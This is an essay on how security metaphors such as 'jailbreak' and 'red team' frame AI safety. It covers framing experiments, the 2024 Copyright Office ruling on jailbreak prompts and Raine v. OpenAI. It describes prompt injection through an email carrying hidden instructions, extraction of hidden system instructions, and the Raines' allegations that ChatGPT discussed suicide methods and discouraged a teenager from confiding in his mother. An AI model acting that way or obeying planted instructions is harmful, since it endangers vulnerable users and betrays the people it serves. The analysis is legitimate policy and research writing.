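# How security metaphors such as jailbreak and red team frame AI safety problems

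## What the four words mean and how a metaphor frames a problem

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through misuse, accidents or unintended behaviour. Much of its vocabulary comes from prisons, war games, roads and public finance. A user who gets a chatbot to give an answer that its developer meant it to withhold has found a *jailbreak*. Companies hire *red teams* to look for such failures before a product goes on sale. Politicians ask whether the product has *guardrails*, and researchers argue over the *alignment tax*, which is what is lost by making it behave as intended. People who borrow these words tend to borrow assumptions as well, about who is at fault when something goes wrong and what getting things right would mean.

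### Language models and their safeguards

Most of this talk concerns language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from text and answer written requests, or prompts. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At this stage the model will continue almost any text in the way it began, including a recipe for poison. The developer then turns the model into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the kind that human raters, or other models, prefer. The model learns to refuse during this later stage, because the developer includes harmful requests among the examples and rewards the model for declining them.

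Refusal training gives a model a learned tendency to decline, not a list of forbidden topics that a programmer could read, and a model that declines a request in one wording may answer it in another. Developers therefore add other measures. A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Monitoring means looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations, so that staff can investigate or close an account. "Safeguard" is the neutral word for all of these measures, including refusal training. A classifier strict enough to catch more harmful requests will usually also block more harmless ones, such as a nurse asking which dose of a drug is lethal. Engineers call each such mistake a false positive.

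### The four words

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. The word's source domain, the field a metaphor comes from, is the prison, though it reached AI through phone owners who removed manufacturers' restrictions from their own devices. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find failures before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which one team played the enemy. In AI, "guardrail" is a popular word for a safeguard or for a contractual or legal limit on what customers may do with a model. On a road, a guardrail keeps a car from going over the edge. The alignment tax is what a developer gives up in capability, money or time to make a model behave as intended.

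Only jailbreak and red team are security terms, which imply an attacker. Guardrail suggests a driver who might drift off the road, and tax suggests an expense that someone has to pay. These two words are used alongside the security terms because people apply all four to the same safeguards, which one speaker may see as a wall, another as a barrier and another as an expense.

### What a metaphor carries over

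The standard account of how metaphors work is conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out in 1980. Its central claim, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metaphor*, is that people understand abstract things such as time or love by using what they know about concrete ones such as space or journeys. They match the parts of one to the parts of the other, so if love is a journey, lovers are travellers and a quarrel may be a bump in the road. Such a match becomes a frame when it makes some causes, culprits and remedies stand out and hides others. The communication scholar Robert Entman listed in 1993 what a frame can emphasise. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) applies his list to metaphor, which can emphasise particular problems, causal relationships,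 moral evaluations and solutions.

"Jailbreak" compares a model's safeguards to prison walls and its developer to the warden. The inmate could be the user, or it could be the model, with the user as an accomplice outside. Either way, the metaphor implies that the walls are there for good reason, that whoever broke through them is to blame, and that the remedy is a thicker wall. Nothing in a prison corresponds to the developer's earlier decisions about what the model should learn and who should have access to it. When the word is used about phones, sympathy shifts to the person breaking out, because that person owns the device. The word can therefore imply either blame or approval, and a listener may not know which the speaker intends.

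The term "red team" implies an enemy, which makes it natural to measure success by the holes found and patched, and easy to overlook people who are harmed while using a product in good faith. Calling safety a "tax" makes the model without safeguards the baseline and safety a deduction from it. The word "guardrails" leaves open whether anyone should be on the road in the first place. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a blog survey of research on the subject, quotes the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's response to a headline warning that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path: "If we're on a dangerous path, will guardrails help?"

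These readings come from the everyday sense of the words, and people don't have to draw them. To find out whether they do, one can ask in any real case whom the word leads people to hold responsible, what it leads them to count as success, and what it leads them to overlook.

### Do metaphors change what people think?

The best-known experiments are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. The report described crime as a wild beast preying on the city for half the students and as a virus infecting the city for the rest, with the same crime figures in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of the virus group, which more often proposed social reform and looking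 for root causes. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced their answer, and most cited the statistics instead.

A second experiment varied only one word ("Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus") and still produced a gap, 71% to 54%. The gap disappeared (64% and 65%) when people merely supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. In another pair of experiments, participants chose which side of the problem to look into. When the metaphor was in the opening sentence, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group picked police or prisons. The effect disappeared when the metaphor was in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor gives readers a structure into which they fit whatever comes next. If that is right, a word like jailbreak should influence readers most when it appears in a headline.

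Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, then reported the effect again among people who picked from a list of possible policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, challenged this version. They pointed out that the Addison report was full of other metaphors (the city's "defense systems have weakened") and that no group had read a plain version. They added a group for whom crime was called a "problem", wrote texts without the supporting metaphors, and in two of their four experiments also asked for people's policy preferences before they read the text. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the experiments, which had 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants. In the two with a before-and-after comparison, people shifted towards enforcement after reading about crime, whatever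 the text called it. Steen and colleagues acknowledged that the first three experiments were too small to rule out a small effect, and ran the larger fourth experiment for that reason.

The reply depended on reclassifying one policy in the list, neighbourhood watch programmes. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that Americans' view of these programmes had changed. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had rated them about 59 in the earlier research but about 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted them as reform and pooled part of the Steen data with a new experiment, for a total of 876 people. The effect reappeared, with 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers choosing enforcement. Under the old classification, the same data showed an effect in the wrong direction.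 An effect that reverses when one of five answers is reclassified is weak evidence, even if there is a decent reason for the change. In their cleaner test, 521 people chose between just two options, street patrols and education reform, and 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group. That difference is statistically significant by the usual threshold, though not by much (p = 0.039).

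The effect of metaphor also appears to have shrunk relative to that of political party. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that a metaphor could affect opinion more than party did. But in their pooled 2015 data, 50.7% of Republicans and 26.6% of Democrats chose enforcement, a gap more than five times as wide as the one between the beast and virus metaphors. Other studies have had mixed results. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* reports the crime effect again, whereas *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* reports no overall effect of describing the pandemic as a war, only differences within some subgroups.

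Cancer is a closer parallel to computer security, because people usually talk about it as an enemy. In three studies for *The war on prevention* (2014), the psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found that people who read about cancer as an enemy became less willing to cut back on habits that raise their risk, and no more willing to go for check-ups or treatment. People don't think of holding back as part of fighting, so the metaphor made a remedy with no counterpart in its source domain less appealing. These studies are about the best experimental support for the idea that a metaphor can hide things.

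*The War on Prevention II* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2019) reports four studies in which online participants read about a patient whose illness was described as a battle, a journey, or simply a disease to treat. Battle readers expected treatment to be harder in all four studies, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. Across the studies combined, it was 0.23 standard deviations. In the one study that measured fatalism about preventing cancer, battle readers were slightly more fatalistic, scoring 2.53 on a five-point scale against 2.24, although 19% of them had quit before reaching that question, compared with 11% of the journey group. The battle metaphor did not produce the vigilance its users hope for. When asked about a worrying symptom, 33% of battle readers and 30% of journey readers said they would put off seeing a doctor, a difference well within chance.

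### How large the effect is

Brugman and colleagues give the broadest estimate, combining 91 studies of political messages, with 34,783 participants, that compared a metaphorical version with a plain one. That criterion excluded the 2011 crime experiments but included all four by Steen and colleagues. The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.11, meaning the two groups' averages were about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the metaphor will lean further the metaphor's way than a randomly chosen reader of the plain version about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

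The average combines two kinds of studies, and the difference between them matters for the vocabulary of AI safety. Some studies changed only words, for instance by putting the euro "under fire". Others built a whole message on a metaphorical idea, as when a news report treats an election as a game and focuses on who is ahead, whether or not it uses sporting terms. Brugman and colleagues found a *d* of 0.04 for words and 0.22 for concepts. On that evidence, replacing "jailbreak" with a neutral phrase in a single article should change very little. The larger figure may be the better guide when a company sorts its staff into attackers and defenders and counts successful attacks, because the metaphor then affects more than word choice, though this is an extrapolation from political news.

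The effect also varied by outcome. Metaphorical words changed attitudes by only 0.03 but beliefs by 0.27, though the figure for beliefs comes from just 16 studies and has a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.48. Beliefs here include whom people blame and how threatened they feel, so a judgement about who is at fault for a jailbreak would count as one. The combined studies showed no reliable effect on what people intended to do, and none measured actual political behaviour. Publication bias may have inflated the totals somewhat, since the average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and similar work. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor a Meta-Analysis* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002), which covered metaphor in general, also found a small effect on attitudes, a correlation of 0.07.

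All this research deals with readers who meet a metaphor once, in a text about somebody else's problem, whereas AI researchers use their metaphors every working day. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or it might make the metaphor so familiar that nobody thinks of a prison when they hear "jailbreak". Hauser and Schwarz also raise a measurement problem. If a metaphor is already active in people's minds, mentioning it again will change nothing that an experimenter can see, however much the metaphor has shaped their thinking.

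### Metaphors in AI policy and in public opinion

Institutions may respond to words in ways that surveys of readers cannot detect. In *AI is Like…* (2023), a review of the scholarship for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas distinguished five stages at which a metaphor can affect what a society does with a technology, including invention, research and the setting of the regulatory agenda. By one account, engineers who thought of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" kept believing in it after General Motors abandoned its early model. A metaphor can also affect which scholars take an interest in a technology, as when the likeness between software code and legal text drew in lawyers. On the regulatory agenda, campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines benefited from language that made the injuries vivid, but campaigners had less success with "killer robots".

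At the fourth stage, when officials draft policy, a metaphor makes some tools seem more suitable than others. If they call AI a "product", product-safety law seems the natural way to regulate it, and risks that arise during development get little attention. The last stage is in the courts, where artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Some on the other side compared the programs to an art inspector who measures pictures but keeps none. The choice of metaphor bears on whether anyone infringed copyright. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* takes the example nearest to security from Maas. The American military described "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, which helped to justify its role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command.

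Such histories are suggestive, but nobody can rerun them with a different word, and people with an interest in a policy often choose the metaphor. The Pentagon had reasons to want a cyber command whatever it called the internet. Maas notes that in the crime experiments a majority favoured law and order even when crime was described as a virus. Maas's catalogue of 55 analogies lists things that AI itself is likened to, such as a brain, a weapon or a new kind of electricity. It does not include jailbreak, red team, guardrail or alignment tax, which describe what people do to AI systems or put around them.

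The same limit applies to the largest collection of public metaphors. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about a thousand Americans in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They grouped the 11,790 valid answers, first by software and then by hand, into 20 dominant metaphors, and used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each answer made AI appear. Human-likeness rose by 34% over the period and warmth by 41%. The metaphors and scores together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI, and slightly less of the variation in their willingness to use it. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. But participants chose their own metaphors, and someone who already distrusts AI will choose "thief", so we cannot tell from the correlation whether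 hearing the word affects people.

No known experiment has tested the four safety words themselves. Making Science Public found no academic metaphor analysis of the discourse around "guardrails" or "alignment". An experiment would be simple to design. Researchers could give two groups the same account of an incident, with "jailbreak" in one version and "a prompt that got past the safeguards" in the other, and ask how much of the blame belongs to the user and how much to the company. The obstacle is sample size. If the true effect is the 0.27 that Brugman and colleagues found for beliefs, a little over 200 readers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it is the overall 0.04 for metaphorical words, the researchers would need nearly 10,000 in each group.

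## Is prompting past a safeguard a break-in? The 2024 US copyright ruling

Phone owners were talking about jailbreaks fifteen years before chatbot users were. When Apple's first iPhone went on sale in June 2007, owners couldn't install other companies' programs, but within weeks hobbyists had found ways to add their own. They called this jailbreaking, partly as a pun on a Unix term. In Unix, the family of operating systems that includes the iPhone's, a "jail" confines a program to one part of the machine, and the hobbyists were breaking out of one.

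Apple considered jailbreaking its phones illegal under Section 1201 of the US copyright act, which Congress added in 1998 with piracy in mind. The section forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, won an exemption for people who jailbreak a phone to run programs they have lawfully obtained. The Register reasoned that copyright did not protect Apple's interest in deciding what its customers could run. The Copyright Office has since adopted the term itself. Its *2021 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* has a chapter headed "Computer Programs—Jailbreaking".

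OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days users were sharing prompts that got it to answer requests OpenAI had trained it to refuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples on 2 December under the title *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. The "jail" in this case is the model's refusal training. Jailbreaking a phone was a different act, because it altered the software on a device that the person had bought. The Register noted in 2010 that a typical phone jailbreak changed fewer than 50 bytes of Apple's code out of more than 8 million. A chatbot user alters nothing, since the model runs on the company's servers and is unchanged for the next customer.

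Some people still use "jailbreak" as phone owners did, to suggest liberation. One of the best-known writers of jailbreak prompts goes by Pliny the Liberator, which implies that the model is a prisoner. Companies have more reason to see the prompter as an intruder. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, using as evidence articles that ChatGPT had reproduced. In February 2024, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. The newspaper's lawyer replied that it had simply used the products to look for evidence.

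### What the researchers wanted

Academics and security testers also write jailbreak prompts, and in 2024 they asked for their own exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the recommendation by the Register, Shira Perlmutter, traces the request to a petition from Jonathan Weiss, who wanted permission to get around access controls on generative AI models to study their biases. Other supporters widened this to "AI trustworthiness research", covering discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful outputs in general. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but supporters feared it would not protect someone who got a chatbot to produce racist text, because that isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

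NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, lists the supporters and opponents, with no AI developers among them (NTIA, 2024). The supporters included the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection for security research; HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay hackers to report flaws; and researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford. Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer-crime section also wrote in favour of research that goes beyond security. The section expected independent testing of AI to protect the public much as computer security research had. The opponents were trade bodies for films, music, games and news, the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and an association of app makers.

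The opponents worried mainly that the exemption would be too broad. Manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for computers that run AI might cover the devices that section 1201 was meant to protect. They also argued that the researchers had not identified any access control that blocked their work. In their view, the companies' terms of service stopped the research, and the Copyright Office cannot release anyone from a contract.

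The researchers' proposed wording suited phones better than the AI systems in their examples. They had modelled it on the security exemption, which covers work on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of the system's owner. But all their examples of obstructed research involved chatbots and image generators on companies' own servers, where the researchers owned no device and the operator had not given permission. With permission, they would not have needed an exemption. The phone comparison works much better for models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. Researchers can run these on their own machines, where nobody can close their account, and Perlmutter cited evidence that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's models for that reason. The supporters gave no example of section 1201 obstructing research on downloadable models.

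### How the Register reasoned

Perlmutter narrowed the request to hosted services, then considered whether a chatbot's safeguards control access to a copyrighted work and whether a jailbreak prompt circumvents them.

Under the statute, a measure controls access if it ordinarily requires a person to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password system is the standard example. Perlmutter sorted chatbot safeguards into input and output filters, hidden instructions that the developer adds to each prompt, and training. She found that none of them works like a password, because a user can get an answer with "a near infinite variety of prompts".

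It is also unclear where the supposed barrier lies. One study in the record found that OpenAI's filters missed phishing-related content 60% of the time when nobody was trying to evade them. In a test of 200 requests, an Nvidia moderation system blocked 97 to 99% of the harmful ones but also 2 to 5% of the helpful ones. Perlmutter added that people disagree about which answers a model should withhold.

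On the second question, Perlmutter accepted that a jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard. But section 1201 covers avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing a technological measure, and nothing in the record indicated that the system processes a jailbreak prompt any differently from other prompts. She had already applied similar reasoning to accounts. Most federal district courts have held that someone who uses a valid password without permission does not circumvent the password system, because the system has worked as designed. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban therefore does not violate section 1201, though they may violate the terms of service. Perlmutter also wrote that jailbreak prompts are "not analogous to the 'jailbreaking' discussed in other classes", which means getting into a device's operating system to install or remove software.

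This account of how a chatbot differs from a locked disc is persuasive but narrow, because Perlmutter was considering access to copyrighted works, not harm. A prompt that extracts instructions for a weapon could be very dangerous without circumventing anything in the statute's sense. She also hedged with phrases such as "on this record" and left open whether AI models are copyrightable. In a footnote on researchers who open new accounts, she wrote that her finding was not an approval of the conduct.

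### Why she refused the exemption

If prompting past a safeguard is not circumvention, section 1201 does not forbid it and there is nothing to exempt. This was the main reason for the refusal. Perlmutter thought the research itself was probably lawful, and said that if anyone had an infringement claim against the researchers, all four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use would favor the researchers.

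Perlmutter also found little evidence that fear of section 1201 had stopped anyone. In August 2024 the supporters had sent the Office a letter, the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter Class 4 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers* (2024). It cited a study of jailbreaks in which the researchers ran only a small experiment on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because they feared suspension. She replied that Baidu's account rules had limited the study and that the researchers had not mentioned the statute. In another case Midjourney, an image-generating service, repeatedly banned a researcher testing whether it reproduced copyrighted images. He opened more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney kept his subscription fees, but there was no sign that it had ever threatened him with section 1201.

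NTIA reasoned similarly but reached a different result. It agreed that new accounts and rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send, fell outside the statute, but it made an exception for one kind of jailbreak. If a prompt gets a model to reveal hidden instructions that the developer trained it not to disclose, then in NTIA's view the user has circumvented an access control. This is the hardest case for Perlmutter's reasoning, because the hidden instructions are a text that somebody wrote, and very few prompts will reveal them, though almost any prompt will get some answer from a chatbot. She said only that jailbreak prompts, as the record described them, were unlikely to count as circumvention. The disagreement is over whether training a model to withhold a text can count as an access control, which no court had settled.

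Another of Perlmutter's reasons for refusing was that an exemption for researchers might imply that everyone else who writes such prompts is breaking the law, when they probably are not. This worry about framing is unusual but reasonable, because a researcher who asks for an exemption accepts that getting past a safeguard is a break-in.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) states that the Librarian adopted the Register's recommendations in full. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* and IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking Under DMCA* (2024) reported a defeat. Both headlines describe the request in security terms, although the researchers had sought the exemption because much of their work might not count as security research. Supporters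 of the request were more positive. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* describes the outcome as lower legal risk without the full protection they had sought. In a Security Magazine article by Alger (2024), Casey Ellis of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd went further, saying that good-faith researchers could now use these techniques without fear of reprisal under the statute. His claim is a little too confident, since a court could read section 1201 differently from the Register.

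The word "jailbreak" had no visible effect on the decision, because Perlmutter noticed its borrowed meaning and set it aside. The broader security vocabulary may have mattered earlier, when researchers sought relief under an anti-circumvention law although their main obstacle was a company's power to close their accounts. But they also had an ordinary legal reason to try this, since security researchers had already won an exemption the same way.

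The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due in August 2026, and on 28 October the Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. The first comments are due on 7 December and the last in March 2027. The announcement names only one subject, repair, so it is unclear whether any class covers AI research. The Librarian granted no AI exemption in 2024, so there is none to renew, and supporters would have to make their case from the beginning.

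### Computer-misuse law and safe harbours

Copyright was never the only legal risk. NTIA's own draft of the exemption warned that researchers who qualified could still be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. That act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar put the resulting question in the title of a 2024 paper, *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*

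Much depends on the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, however bad his reason. The test is whether the gates to that part of the computer are up or down. Under that test, most jailbreaks look innocent, because the customer is entitled to send prompts and the model composes the forbidden answer on the spot rather than retrieving it from a closed folder. A prompt that extracts another customer's data would be different. The Court did not decide whether a gate must be technical or can be a contract term, so a company can still argue that its terms of service closed the gate.

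Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the policy does not stop a company from suing, and it has the same gap as the copyright exemption, because a test for bias may not count as security research.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to commit to not taking legal action against good-faith researchers and not suspending their accounts. They argued that the second commitment was necessary because a promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher who has lost access. Perlmutter quoted this point against the exemption, as evidence that changing copyright law would not remove the real obstacle. She was probably right, and this is also the best argument for the second commitment.

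Progress since then has depended on the companies. In January 2026, HackerOne published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard for how organisations should authorise and protect people who test their AI systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It extends a standard that HackerOne issued for ordinary software in 2022. It protects researchers only if the company that runs the system adopts it, and the largest developers have preferred their own arrangements. OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and decides what work to commission from them, in some cases as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. In a proposal for government action, the Federation of American Scientists objected that companies forbid outsiders to test whether their models can be jailbroken in ways that threaten national security, while citing their own internal tests as proof of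 safety. Some developers invite reports of jailbreaks through disclosure programmes, but on their own terms. A company can also cite the same terms of use as a defence in court when a user comes to harm.

All these arrangements treat the company as the owner of the premises, whose permission separates a tester from an intruder. For a hosted model, the company literally is the owner. But requiring its permission is less obviously right when the tester is looking for something the company might prefer to keep quiet, such as whether the product discriminates. A bank can reasonably decide who tests its vault, but few people would let it decide who may check whether it lends fairly.

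### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists "prompt injection" alongside jailbreak prompts among the techniques that the 2024 ruling found lawful under section 1201. Many people use the two terms interchangeably. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in September 2022, has argued against this, most directly in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024).

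Willison uses "jailbreak" for an attempt to get past the safeguards in the model itself, and "prompt injection" for an attack on an application that combines its developer's instructions with text from another source. For example, someone might ask an AI assistant to summarise their email when one message contains hidden instructions to forward private documents to a stranger. The model receives the request and the email as one stream of text and may follow the hidden instructions. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command.

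In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the safeguards, and any harm falls on someone else. That might be the company, if the result is an embarrassing screenshot, or a third party, if the user acts on a dangerous answer. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim and may have done nothing more than open their email. Willison worries that people who consider jailbreaks trivial, because they don't mind if a chatbot says something rude, will dismiss prompt injection for the same reason. Calling both attacks "jailbreaks" can also shift blame, because it encourages people to look for a misbehaving user when the person at the keyboard may be the one who needs protection.

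The legal analysis changes too. Perlmutter wrote that the research before her focused on "a single technique for bypassing guardrails: jailbreak prompts", which researchers typed into services they were using themselves. Her comparison with valid passwords does not apply to a stranger who plants instructions in someone else's email, because the stranger has no right to use that person's account. The Center's summary is accurate if "prompt injection" means a user's own attempt to override a model's instructions, as many writers use it, but it overstates her decision if the term is used in Willison's sense.

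The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes technical standards, has moved towards Willison's distinction. The January 2024 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI classed jailbreaks as "direct prompt injection". The March 2025 edition uses "direct prompting attacks" instead, and defines a jailbreak as one intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs, for instance by getting around its refusals in order to misuse it. That wording casts the user as a wrongdoer, because anyone who jailbreaks a model is by definition an attacker, including an academic testing it for bias. It also uses "circumvent" for the kind of prompt that the Register of Copyrights had found, five months earlier, was unlikely to count as circumvention under copyright law. The two agencies don't contradict each other, since NIST was describing a technique and the Register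 was interpreting a statute, but a lawyer who quotes one definition in the other's setting could easily mislead a court. The 2025 edition is closer to Willison on prompt injection, since it treats the indirect kind as the work of a third party and notes that the person harmed is often the system's main user.

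## Who is at fault when a user gets past a safeguard: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had got past a model's safeguards, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the two sides disagree about what happened and about whether getting past the safeguards counts against Adam or the company.

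### What the family alleges

In their *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025, the Raines write that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. He told it about several attempts, but no safeguard ended the conversation or alerted anyone.

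The Raines call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and point to two changes in OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content about self-harm. That month, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced them with rules that ChatGPT should offer crisis resources and help users feel heard, but "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. ChatGPT still refused outright to reproduce copyrighted books, which the Raines cite as proof that OpenAI knew how to make it refuse.

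They also argue that OpenAI had the information it needed to step in. They say its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age.

The old rule may not have been the safest one, because "I can't answer that" is a poor reply to someone in danger. The clinicians whose open letter the Raines cite wanted ChatGPT to go beyond refusing by stating that it is not human and directing the person to a crisis line. Their proposal supports a better way of ending such conversations, but it does little to justify continuing them for months.

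### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also claimed that in his last weeks he described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted.

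In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI offered its sympathy to the family and objected that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively. It had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its rules. Gizmodo lists three: users under 18 need a parent's consent, nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and nobody may bypass its safeguards. The company attributed the harm, "in whole or in part", to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". PC Gamer, which took this quotation from the Guardian, found it unbelievable that OpenAI would base any part of its defence on a breach of its terms.

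Some of this is legal routine. A defendant usually lists in its answer every defence it might want later, because it can lose the ones it leaves out, and "misuse" and "unforeseeable" are standard terms in product liability cases. The filing doesn't commit OpenAI to telling a jury that a 16-year-old was to blame for his own death.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work. The headline of the article that quoted him, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, includes both accounts. The Decoder reported that Edelson and the family also accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

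| | OpenAI's description | The Raines' description |
|---|---|---|
| What Adam did | Broke the terms of use and got around the safeguards | Used the product in a way its maker could foresee |
| How the safeguards performed | Directed him to help more than 100 times | Never stopped a conversation, and often gave no warning |
| Why he died | Risk factors older than his use of ChatGPT, and misuse of it | A design that put engagement ahead of safety |
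| What should follow | No liability | Damages, and a court order to protect minors |

Neither description needs the word "jailbreak", because "circumvent" and "bypass" also imply a barrier and someone determined to get past it. The Raines also use this language when they write that ChatGPT "taught Adam how to circumvent its safety protocols", meaning that it offered him a pretext for continuing and he took it. So both sides accept that he sometimes got past a safeguard, but they disagree about whether a safeguard so easy to get past was adequate.

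### How product liability treats misuse

Under copyright and computer-misuse law, the dispute is over whether the user broke through a barrier. Product liability starts with the injury and whether the product was reasonably safe for the uses its maker should have expected. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

California has two tests for a defective design, and the Raines rely on both. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It is also defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under this risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

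Foreseeable use includes many kinds of misuse, such as standing on a chair or a small child opening a bottle. Carmakers must design for foreseeable crashes, even though they don't intend their customers to crash. In California, misuse defeats a claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and so counts as the sole cause of the harm. For lesser misuse, a jury can assign the user a share of the fault and reduce the damages by that share.

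This makes the terms of use a weaker defence than they seem, because a company can foresee a use that it forbids. If anything, a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is evidence that OpenAI expected some people to try. The terms may still help the company argue that Adam shared the fault, or that he had notice of the limits.

How the events are described matters most for causation. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, so that an earlier wrong is not its legal cause, though they recognise exceptions. That rule seems to fit if Adam defeated protections that were working. But if they failed in ordinary conversation, his suicide is what they were meant to prevent, and it can hardly excuse their failure. California law requires the Raines to show only that the defect was a substantial factor in his death, not the sole cause. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's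 earlier suicidal thoughts could help either side, because it suggests both that he might have died anyway and that he was the kind of user who most needs the safeguard.

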